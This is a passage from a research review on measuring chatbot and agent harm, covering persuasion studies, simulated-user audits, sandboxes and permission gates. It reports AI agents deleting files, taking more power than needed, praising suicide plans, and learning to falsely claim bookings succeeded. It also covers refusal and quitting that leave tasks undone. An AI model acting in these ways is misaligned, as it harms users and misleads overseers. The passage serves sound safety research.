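The experiment lacked nearly every protection that the pain volunteers had. Nobody screened the users for vulnerability, and users could not withdraw because they didn't know they were in a study. The experiment also could not have found where harm begins, because it measured success by the "delta", a mark that users award to a comment that changed their mind. A delta shows that a comment persuaded someone, but not whether the persuasion hurt or helped them.

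The researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy, since people who know about an attempt to persuade them may resist it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing participants the chatbot's persuasive instructions before a conversation about British politics reduced its influence. In *Just the Facts*, however, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The estimated reduction was 1.8 points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 2.5, so a moderate reduction remains possible. Consent may therefore distort some persuasion experiments more than others.

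Fully disclosing a hidden influence to volunteers removes part of what the experimenter wants to measure. Pain research never had this problem, because a volunteer can know exactly what the pendulum will do and still feel the blow.

Volunteers can instead agree to a study whose exact purpose they will learn later. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, gave participants educational material every week and explained the research aims at the end. This seems acceptable when the concealed part is mild and the researchers can undo its effects, for instance by showing people the opposing arguments. It would be much harder to defend for strong emotional dependence, because an explanation at the end doesn't remove an attachment. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which describes the same MIT and OpenAI trial, participants gave explicit consent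 and received $100 for finishing. The payment is fair for a month's work, but it also gives someone who feels worse a reason to stay in the trial.

### A legal line without a number

EU legislators have set a legal threshold anyway, in the AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or others.

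The Act sets no measured level at which harm becomes significant. Its preamble mentions important effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests, and states that harm can build up over time. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines call for case-by-case judgement, based on factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the people are. A court can therefore consider a lonely teenager and a professional investor separately, which a single threshold would not allow.

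An agent cannot check for "significant harm" before it acts in the way a robot can check a limit of 0.49 joules. The covert chatbot of Velez and colleagues was deceptive, but it shifted support for a policy by only one percentage point. That is hardly significant for a single user. Among ten million users, it would change 100,000 answers, perhaps enough to decide a close vote. Whether that amounts to significant harm to a "group of persons" is a legal and political question that no experiment on individuals can answer.

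Developers can still turn a vague standard into rules that software can check. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew up a code for chatbots with advice from psychologists and people who work on online safety. Among other things, the code forbids chatbots from claiming a body or life experiences, flattering users unprompted, or prolonging a conversation beyond what the user wanted. They tested 26 models on 969 messages taken or adapted from real conversations. The best model, Grok-4.7, broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, while several open-weight models broke them in about 60%.

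A developer can use such a code without waiting for a threshold. However, Huang and colleagues did not measure whether people who use a model with fewer violations become less dependent. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports some of the rules, because people became more attached to the warmer models, which claimed feelings and life experiences. But the warmest model, which would presumably break the most rules, produced less attachment than a moderately warm one.

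## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

It would be unethical to assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that might feed their delusions, just to see who got worse. Researchers who study severe psychological harm therefore use language models to simulate users, much as other researchers use pig tissue to study cuts. These simulations have exposed many failures in chatbots, but there is little evidence that simulated users deteriorate as real people do.

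A typical test uses three language models. The first plays the user, and its instructions describe a psychological vulnerability, what the user wants from the conversation, and how the user speaks. The second is the chatbot under test. The third is a judge, which scores each of the chatbot's replies against written definitions of harmful behaviour.

### SIM-VAIL

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind called SIM-VAIL. VAIL stands for "Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops", in which a chatbot's normally helpful behavior makes a particular user's problem worse. For example, reassurance comforts most worried people, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may keep coming back for more of it.

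Three psychiatrists wrote the 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six intentions. A user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve or help with a risky plan, give reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms, or glorify distress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. Each simulated user talked three times with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.

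The simulated user had to play a person and also plan messages that were likely to make the chatbot fail. It could not directly ask for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

The judge scored 39 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10. Thirteen of them concerned mental health, including encouraging dependence, reinforcing false beliefs and responding badly to talk of self-harm. The main measure was "concerning behavior", where 10 means clearly harmful.

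Scores, where higher is worse, were highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. The chatbots scored significantly lower when the simulated user was a healthy adult with the same six intentions, so they did not fail equally with everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except Grok.

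Claude Sonnet 4.5 had played the users and was also one of the chatbots tested, so Weilnhammer and colleagues retested it with GPT-5 as user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9. They compared this with GPT-5's 3.02 from the first test, but a different judge had given that score, so the true gap is uncertain.

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. In about 500 conversations, the researchers took the first reply that scored 7 or more on a ten-point scale, replaced it with a safer one, and let both versions continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower in the corrected version, so the benefit of a single correction lasted but was small.

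Weilnhammer and colleagues interpret their results as a lower bound on the real risk, because 30 profiles can't cover everything that happens with real patients. This is reasonable for the range of failures but not for their frequency, since a user who is trying to make a chatbot fail will probably succeed more often than one who isn't.

### Simulations from documented cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. In one, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment believed that a Meta chatbot was a real woman. He set out to meet her, fell on the way and later died.

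GPT-5 summarized what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed. It then wrote five variations of every case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, making 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote all the users' messages, following clinical models of how each condition progresses. One addiction scenario begins with a child chatting about her puppy, and by the last stage she is crying and refreshing the page because the chatbot has gone.

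The researchers sent these messages to four chatbots and collected 157,054 replies. They excluded the harmless opening turns and used GPT-5-mini to classify the remaining 139,808 replies. It classified 53% as improving the user's situation, 10% as making no difference and 37% as worsening it. On average across the six conditions, 87% of GPT-5's replies were classified as improving the situation, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play.

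Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that chatbots miss early warning signs. They base this partly on the finding that 55% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, but those stages contain about half the messages, so the figure means little by itself. The results for individual models are better evidence. GPT-5 improved matters in 76% of its replies at the first stage and 93% at the fourth, when the signs were more obvious. In one suicide scenario, Google's Gemma 3 praised the user as practical and brave for setting bills to pay automatically, writing down passwords and labelling a folder of documents for a niece.

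GPT-5 scripted the user's messages in advance, so the user gets worse whatever the chatbot replies. Even a perfect answer at the first stage can't help the child with the puppy, so her decline is no evidence of the chatbot's effect on her. "Worsens" only means that GPT-5-mini rated a reply as making further harm more likely. GPT-5-mini was also given a description of the scenario that included the expected outcome, which the chatbot was not given. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave a comparison with clinicians' judgements to future work.

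SIM-VAIL's simulated users do react to what the chatbot writes, but they are also instructed to provoke failures. A user may get worse because of those instructions, so SIM-VAIL can't isolate the chatbot's effect on the user either.

### Do clinicians find them realistic?

The easiest way to check a simulated user is to ask experts whether it seems real. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges, each with one user message and the chatbot's reply. The doctors gave the user messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called 1% of them clearly artificial.

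The doctors also rated how concerning the replies were. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and at 0.41 with one another's. The judge's ratings therefore match a doctor's about as well as another doctor's would, but a correlation of 0.41 means that one doctor's ratings account for just 17% of the variation in another's. None of the ten doctors who named their specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the whole conversations, and those scores matched the judge's more closely than the doctors' did.

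The doctors saw one exchange at a time, so they could tell whether a message sounded like a person, but not whether a person would deteriorate over ten turns as the simulated user did.

Sounding like a person is also an easy test to pass. For the EUDAIMONIA benchmark, which tests chatbots against a code of social behaviour, Huang and colleagues had language models rewrite real users' messages. Seven people then tried to pick the real message from pairs of real and rewritten ones. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

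Clinicians may not know what to compare a simulated user with. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another test of chatbots with simulated users, notes that clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, whereas people are usually much more direct with chatbots. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people with experience or knowledge of treating substance use rated simulated patients as fairly realistic, but some noticed that patients described as ready to change sounded hopeless in the session. *SimAI* (2026), which presents a simulator based on psychological theory, acknowledges that professionals' approval does not show that the simulated processes match those in real patients.

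### Do they differ as real people do?

A group of simulated users can be unrealistic even if each member is convincing. *The Average Patient* (2026) examined this by having 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two real people with the same total can have quite different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate.

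On every questionnaire, real people with the same total score differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients did. The simulated patients tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level. Real people with high PHQ-9 totals answered "not at all" 10 to 15% of the time, while no model did so more than 4.5% of the time. In a separate study of trauma symptoms, students told to fake an injury for money resembled injured students more closely than the models did.

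The paper explains the lack of variety with an inequality. Let $\Pi$ be the description the model receives, $\hat X_k$ its answer to question $k$, and $\hat X$ all its answers together. Then

$$H(\hat X) \le H(\Pi) + \sum_k H(\hat X_k \mid \Pi),$$

where $H$ measures variety in bits. Simulated patients can differ only because their descriptions differ or because the model answers the same description differently each time. A description that merely names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits, and models tend to repeat their answers. Running the same few descriptions thousands of times therefore adds few new kinds of patient. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words works better. In simulated interviews, it restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

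Variety matters for setting limits because a limit has to protect sensitive people as well as typical ones. In the Magdeburg model for a blunt object pressing on the back of the hand, 5% of people feel pain at 47 newtons. If researchers had used simulated volunteers with the right median but only a third of the real spread ($a$ = 0.093 instead of 0.28), they would have put the 5th percentile at 81 newtons. About 27% of real people feel pain at that force. *The Average Patient* measured symptoms, not thresholds, but if simulated users' thresholds varied too little, a chatbot limit based on them would be too lenient in the same way.

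### Do they react as real people do?

Whether a conversation deteriorates depends on how the user responds to the chatbot. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026, a different Huang from the one behind EUDAIMONIA) compared real and simulated responses at the same point in about 1,800 real conversations, just after ChatGPT had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

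This simulator reacted mainly to whether ChatGPT was right. When ChatGPT endorsed a false belief, 12% of real users objected, but the simulator objected 58% of the time. It sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and ChatGPT agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator explained what was wrong with it.

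A simulated user like this would be a poor stand-in for someone with delusions. A chatbot that confirms a delusion is dangerous because the person believes it, and a simulator that keeps checking the facts would make the chatbot look safer than it is. SIM-VAIL's instructions may prevent this by giving the simulated user firm beliefs. Two newer Claude models came closer to real users in how they responded to challenges and endorsements, though they objected far more often overall. The choice of simulator can therefore change a test's result.

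Simulators can also make an AI agent look more successful than it is with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this when it compared 31 simulators with 451 people who were getting an agent to do tasks for them. The simulators were excessively cooperative and lacked realistic frustration. Those tasks were unrelated to mental health, but *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated patients with depression to human ones and also finds differences in behaviour.

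### Do their predictions come true?

The most convincing test would be to predict from simulated conversations which chatbots harm people, or which people they harm, and then check the prediction. Neither SIM-VAIL nor the case-based study did this. Weilnhammer and colleagues state that their method is not meant to predict the risk to an individual. The 18 documented cases have known outcomes, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used those cases to write the scenarios, so a simulation that ends the same way does not confirm that the method can predict harm.

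Researchers can check simulated people against real ones when someone has recorded what the real people did. Huang cites a study that compared simulated customers with actual purchases and found that the simulation understated differences between groups. For emotional dependence, researchers could put simulated users through the five levels of warmth that Kirk and colleagues tested and see whether attachment again peaks at a moderate level. Predicting the results of a new trial before publication would be a better test, because the old results may be in the language model's training data.

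Even a successful prediction would cover only the mild effects that a trial with volunteers allows, not a psychotic breakdown.

### Scoring the chatbot is not measuring the harm

SIM-VAIL's scores and EUDAIMONIA's results describe the chatbot's replies. Huang and colleagues write that they measure "precursors of harm" and that measuring harm itself would require observing users over time. They do not claim that a single reply that breaks their rules harms anyone.

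They give three reasons for linking these behaviours to harm. The first is a small number of court cases about young people who died by suicide or had sexual relationships with chatbots. The second is research showing that flattery, agreement and sharing personal details make people like each other more. The third is public concern. The research makes it plausible that a flattering chatbot attracts people, but the court cases are too few to show how often attachment leads to harm.

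EUDAIMONIA also includes a test with simulated users. Huang and colleagues continued 270 conversations for three more turns each, with a language model writing the user's messages. The chatbots broke a rule during these later turns in 82% of cases where their first reply had broken it, and in 46% of cases where it had not. The first reply therefore helps predict a chatbot's later behavior, but the test did not measure the effect on real users.

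Developers can use chatbot scores to compare models or to check that a new version is no worse than the last. But they have no basis for treating a score of 4 as safe and 7 as dangerous until someone has linked the scores to effects on real people, as the pain studies did for force.

### The people who label disturbing material

Replacing vulnerable users with simulated ones doesn't remove all the harm from the process, because people still have to read disturbing conversations to check the automated judge. Others write or label the examples developers use to build safety tests and filters.

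*Locating Risk* (2025) lists documented effects of such work, including secondary trauma, burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) cites a study that found moderate to severe distress among content moderators. We can't infer from that study how many data labellers are affected, since their material and working conditions may differ. Crowdworkers, who take on small tasks online, may be worse off, because they often get little or no warning about disturbing content and are less likely to have an employer who offers psychological support.

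Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, have to invent disturbing material as well as read it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds that companies may require them to keep their findings confidential, which could make it harder to talk about a distressing day at work.

Automation can reduce the exposure considerably. SIM-VAIL's doctors read about 6% of its 6,329 exchanges, in sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes, and a language model scored the rest. *SURE* (2026), a framework for AI safety, used language models to generate part of its dataset so that crowdworkers would see less harmful content. The company that hired the workers was also told to warn them beforehand. But *Locating Risk* points out that as routine labelling is automated, people are increasingly left with the sensitive material. Each remaining worker could then see more of the worst material,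 even while seeing less overall.

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) suggests limiting daily exposure, letting workers opt out, offering mental health support and sharing difficult tasks across a team. These precautions are sensible, but an employer choosing a daily limit would need to know how distress grows with the amount and severity of the material. According to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), there is little psychological research on red-teamers' mental health or on how the risk varies with the severity of the content.

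## How is a language agent kept from doing harm while it learns?

Simulated users can stand in for the people a chatbot talks to, but many language models now also send emails, edit files, make payments and run code. They do this through tools, which are programs that carry out an action when the model calls them. Such an agent can do serious harm in one step, as Claude did when it deleted the law professor's syllabus. An agent that is still learning will also try steps that nobody expected.

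Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, explain why trial and error is riskier for a language agent than in a game. A training program can reset a game after every attempt, but resetting doesn't bring back deleted data or cancel a request to a live service. The reward also tends to depend only on whether the agent finished the task, so an agent told to free disk space can earn the full reward by deleting system files.

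### Practising on a copy

The main safeguard is to let the agent practise on a copy of its environment. In the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) treats this as non-negotiable for agents that work on websites, and warns that an exploring agent connected to a real delete button may press it ten thousand times in one night.

The copy can be a sandbox, a duplicate of the website or computer with no connection to the real one. It can also be a mock service, a simple program that answers requests as the real service would. The mock services in *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) return realistic errors, such as a missing file, so that the agent learns to recover from them.

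Building a copy of every service takes a lot of work, so some developers have a language model imitate the tools instead. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a description of the tools, a sample transcript and everything the agent had done so far. Whenever the agent used a tool, o4-mini wrote a plausible result. In one example, the imitating model had no customer record to look up, so it made up an address, a date of birth and a credit card. At the end, o4-mini gave the agent a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 if not.

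On a test of customer service for an airline and a shop, a small open model's score rose from 23.8% to 49.3% after it trained on simulated transcripts, and then to 51.0% after it practised with simulated tools. Most of the gain therefore came from studying examples rather than from trial and error.

Developers also avoid live services for practical reasons. *ParaAgent* (2026) lists cost, instability and privacy. It describes a model trained on 241,949 real requests and replies to imitate such services. *PhGPO* (2026) adds that imitated tools have no side effects on the outside world.

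### What a copy misses

When a language model imitates a tool, the imitation is only as accurate as the model. If o4-mini wrongly lets a customer cancel a payment after it has gone through, the agent will learn to rely on cancelling. The reward may not correct this, because o4-mini also assigns it. The system in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) depends even more on language models, which also invent the tasks and play the user.

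Even a perfect copy of the software would leave out the people the agent could harm. A mock email service can log that the agent sent a message, but nobody reads it, feels insulted or acts on a false claim in it. A sandbox can record that the agent deleted a folder, but not that the folder held a year of somebody's lecture notes. The robot simulator had the same limitation, because it could calculate the force on a hand but not whether the person would feel pain.

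ToolEmu, a widely used test of agent safety, fills this gap by having people write down the risks in advance. It contains 144 tasks with simulated tools for areas such as banking, patient records and traffic control. A second language model scores the agent's actions against a list of risks for each task, so the test can only score harms that somebody thought of. The simulation can also be deliberately set up so that an agent meets more dangerous situations than it would in ordinary use.

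Good behaviour on a copy also proves little if the agent can tell the copy from the real system and behaves differently there.

### Widening permissions in stages

Verma recommends giving an agent more freedom in five stages:

1. The agent imitates recorded examples of the task.
2. It learns from pairs of recorded actions, one that a checking program approved and one that it rejected.
3. It practises by trial and error in a sandbox or with mock services.
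4. Developers test it in dry-run mode, in which the software goes through the motions without making real changes.
5. It works on the live system, with limits on what it may do and how often, and a person confirms risky actions.

The agent can take irreversible actions only at the last stage. This is one practitioner's advice, not a measured result, but *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar progression, from agents that only make recommendations to agents that act on their own within audited limits. An agent should advance when it has shown that it is reliable.

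The number of practice tasks limits how much reliability a sandbox can demonstrate. An agent that does harm in 0.3% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 practice tasks without doing harm. It would do harm in about 300 of 100,000 live tasks, even if those resemble the practice ones.

Developers therefore restrict what the agent can do on the live system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends "least privilege", under which an agent gets only the permissions its current task requires and needs explicit authorization for more. Agents don't reliably restrict themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that six of the 11 agents tested in 544 scenarios chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

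*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse, and stricter rules in areas such as health care. Applying this requires knowing which actions are reversible. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for those whose effects are hardest to undo. They put 115 tools in R4, which includes any tool meant to send content to outsiders. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo, so the draft labels may understate how hard some effects are to undo.

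Waghmare and Sufi also built a gate that asks a person for approval before any action in the top three classes. If the agent has read data that might be private or contain hidden instructions, the gate treats sending anything to an unapproved destination as R4. They applied it to recordings of an older Claude model. In 29 recordings, an attack had succeeded and they could trace it to a particular action. The gate would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, while a simple rule that distinguished reading from writing would have asked in 18. In 1,209 ordinary recordings, the gate would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. The recordings can't show how people would have answered, and someone who gets that many requests may start approving them without reading.

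### Learning from a one-bit danger signal

Sandboxes and permissions restrict an agent without teaching it what is harmful. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested whether an agent could work out a constraint from a signal that contains only one bit of information, "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The method, EPO-Safe, leaves the language model itself unchanged. The agent learns by rewriting a short list of rules in its own instructions:

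1. The agent reads its current rules, which at first tell it only to reach the target efficiently, and writes a complete plan.
2. The test world carries out the plan.
3. After several attempts, the agent sees its rewards and which steps were dangerous, but not why or how dangerous they were.
4. It looks for a pattern and writes new rules for the next round.

The agent sees a warning only after its whole plan has run, so nothing blocks the dangerous act. In one series of runs in five test worlds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 11 warnings in the first round and none in the next two. These runs were simulated. On a live system, the agent would have done the harm before learning to avoid it.

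The five worlds are small grids, and Gallego also wrote five text versions about office and programming tasks. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden score that also counts safety. In one grid, the shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. That route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a short detour earns 43 on both. After one round of warnings, the agent wrote that pushing the box from the north was dangerous but pushing it from the west was safe.

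For comparison, Gallego had another agent revise its rules using only the visible reward. The table gives some of the median hidden scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the last round. Higher scores are safer.

| Test world | Danger signal | Reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Moving past a box | 43 | 35 |
| Keeping to a rule when unsupervised | 25 | 17 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 |
| Tempting item that scrambles later actions | 44 | 44 |
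| Moving a database | 46 | 38 |
| Answering support tickets | 10 | −1 |

Reward alone taught the agent to avoid the scrambling item, because taking it cut the visible reward from 44 to about 1. In the other five worlds in the table, the agent with the danger signal scored higher. The result for the unsupervised world is uncertain, because Gallego's text gives a score of 41, while the results table gives a median of 25 with a range from 17 to 41.

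Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The boat race is weak evidence for this, because the agent's visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5. It got worse at both reward and safety, rather than gaining reward at the expense of safety. With the support tickets, an agent that never revised its rules scored −10, so reflecting on reward had helped a little.

The larger question is who provides the signal. Gallego computed it from the hidden score, so somebody had already defined the harm. Gallego replies that recognizing a dangerous step is easier than writing a rule that prevents it. This is plausible, since the pain volunteers could say "stop" without knowing any biomechanics.

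The method tolerates false alarms fairly well. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, though by 59% in the unsupervised world. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to be worse, because the agent can't learn about a danger that nobody flags. People may not notice that they are being manipulated or becoming dependent, so missed warnings could be common for these harms.

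The rules may also fail in new situations. In one grid, pressing a button disables the agent's off switch. The agent correctly learned to avoid the button, but its rule describes that cell only as a hazard. The rule gives the agent no reason to avoid disabling an off switch that looks different.

### Does safety training last?

Developers more often teach constraints by changing the model itself, and they usually then train it further for other purposes. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether the safety lasts through this later training. It used four open models and tasks from ToolEmu, most of which are legitimate requests with hidden risks. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but does not give the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 milligrams before safety training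 and asked for the dose afterwards.

Plaut collected transcripts from 27 models and scored each from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The four models then learned from pairs of transcripts to prefer the one with the higher score. Some trained on safety alone, some on helpfulness alone, and some on safety and then helpfulness. If $s_S$, $s_H$ and $s_{SH}$ are the safety scores after these three kinds of training, the share of the safety gain that survives is

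$$\frac{s_{SH}-s_H}{s_S-s_H}.$$

This averaged 84%, with individual results ranging from 64% to 105%. To make sure that the models hadn't just learned one judge's preferences, Plaut had a different language model score the final tests.

Earlier studies mostly found safety training fragile, but they tested whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from handling ordinary requests carefully. A less encouraging possible explanation for the 84% is that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. That would also explain why safety training wiped out nearly all the gains in helpfulness when Plaut reversed the order. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out.

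Across all the training runs, models that became safer also became less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both at once. Safety and helpfulness don't always conflict, since an agent can get the top score on both by looking up the missing information before acting. The training data contained examples of this, but none of the trained models learned to do it consistently.

### Rewarding safety and usefulness together

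Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, had more success with agents that search for information before answering. Training a model only to answer correctly made it more likely to help with dangerous requests, so they mixed ordinary questions with dangerous ones. A correct answer to an ordinary question earned 1 point. For a dangerous request, the reward was essentially

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s + 0.01\,q).$$

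Here $s$ is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. The term $q$ adds a point for each safe search and subtracts 3.5 for each unsafe one, with later searches counting slightly less. Any properly formatted safe answer therefore scores higher than any unsafe one, and a safe answer that offers useful alternatives scores higher than a bare refusal.

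On three sets of dangerous requests, a model trained only to answer correctly gave harmful answers 32%, 36% and 87% of the time. Training with the combined reward reduced these figures to 2.2%, 0.2% and 1.9% without making the model less accurate on ordinary questions. A smaller model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 49% of the most cunningly worded requests. The same language model judged the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. The agents also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains less dangerous material than the open web.

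Zhan and colleagues also tried blocking unsafe searches without retraining the agent, much as a robot's shield blocks unsafe movements. On the first set, this lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 32% to 31%. Blocking a robot arm's movement prevents the collision, but an agent whose search is blocked can still write a harmful answer from what it learned in training.

### Does a language agent have a stop state?

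A robot's shield relies on a stop state, such as standing still for an arm. The obvious equivalent for a language agent is to quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested quitting with 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 tasks. They told the agents to quit and explain why if they needed more information to act safely or could not rule out harm from any available action.

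In one task, a user wanted to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. The agent sent everything to the first address when it didn't have the instruction, but stopped and asked which one to use when it did.

On average, the instruction raised safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. The models differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became no safer.

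Claude's helpfulness score fell by only 0.015 when it abandoned 72% of its tasks, which seems implausibly little. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. But Plaut, who supervised their study, later found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness score mostly measures whether the agent finished the task *safely*. After Plaut removed safety from the score, a complete refusal typically earned 0, while offering the user clear options earned 2. If the earlier study used the original score, as its description suggests, quitting probably reduces helpfulness by more than 0.03.

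Asking a question is therefore usually a better way to stop than refusing, but penalties may not teach an agent to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes agents that learned from negative examples. None of them learned to ask which person the user meant when a contact was ambiguous. Plaut's models saw good examples of asking as well as bad examples of guessing, which may be why one of them learned to ask about the dose.

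### When stopping does harm

ToolEmu's safety score can't show whether stopping is harmless, because it is based on the actions an agent carried out. An agent that does nothing would normally get full marks. Plaut points to a task where full marks would clearly be wrong, in which a user reports a fire and asks the agent to send a fire engine, so refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

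Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving patient records to a new system and has shut down the old one. If it quits before the new one works, doctors can't see any records.

The robot's shield avoids such situations by allowing a step only if the arm can still stop safely afterwards. Similarly, an agent could take a step only if it could still finish safely or undo what it had done. Databases already offer something similar by letting several changes be grouped so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Planarian* (2026) describes a way to save an agent's working environment so that a user or the agent can return to an earlier state.

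But a plan to undo something can go out of date. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved version, which erased the later edit. Merging the versions kept both edits when they were in different paragraphs, but could not resolve edits that overlapped. A robot's braking plan stays valid because the shield accounts for every movement a person could make, but nobody can list everything that colleagues might do with a shared file. Restoring a saved version also cannot undo the effects of an email that people have already read.

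In conversation, there may be no neutral option. If someone writes at night that they have taken an overdose, the agent's refusal to discuss self-harm may end the only conversation that person was willing to have. Passing the conversation to a human is better, but only if somebody answers. Ending a long relationship with a chatbot can also hurt, as the separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests.

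Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each kind of task. The agent can wait if a payment is unclear. If there is a fire, it should probably send the nearest engine and alert a human dispatcher. It should keep talking to a person in crisis while it brings in help. Robots sometimes need task-specific fallbacks too, since an arm that has pinned someone's hand has to release it as well as stop.

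### Counterparts in robotics

Restricted permissions and approval gates can block a harmful action on a live system. Training, learned rules and instructions to quit only make the agent less likely to attempt one.

| Safeguard for a language agent | Counterpart in robotics | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, mock services or imitated tools | Simulated arm and animated worker | Engineers can add measured pain limits to the robot's simulation |
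| Permissions that widen in stages | Pain tests that start with harmless contact | Force rises in small steps, but one new permission can allow severe harm |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Safety shield | The shield calculates where the arm and the person could be, while the gate relies on draft labels and attentive people |
| One-bit danger signal | Volunteer who says "stop" after a blow | The first painful blow is mild, but an agent's first mistake can be of any size |
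| Reward for safety and usefulness | Reward for gentle contact | Neither guarantees that the agent stays within a limit |
| Quitting or refusing | Standing still | Quitting can leave a task half done or a person without help |

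## Where does the comparison with robots fail?

Measured limits work for robot arms because contact forces meet four conditions. The arm can't influence the instrument that measures the force, a slightly harder push does only slightly more harm, the harm appears at once in the person touched, and almost everyone accepts pain as a sign of harm. None of these conditions is guaranteed for language agents, though some look easier to meet than others.

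### Can the agent influence the measurement?

A robot pressing on a force gauge can lower the reading only by pressing more gently, which is what the engineer wants. A chatbot rewarded for every thumbs-up can earn more by helping people better, but also by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small safety-trained model and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.

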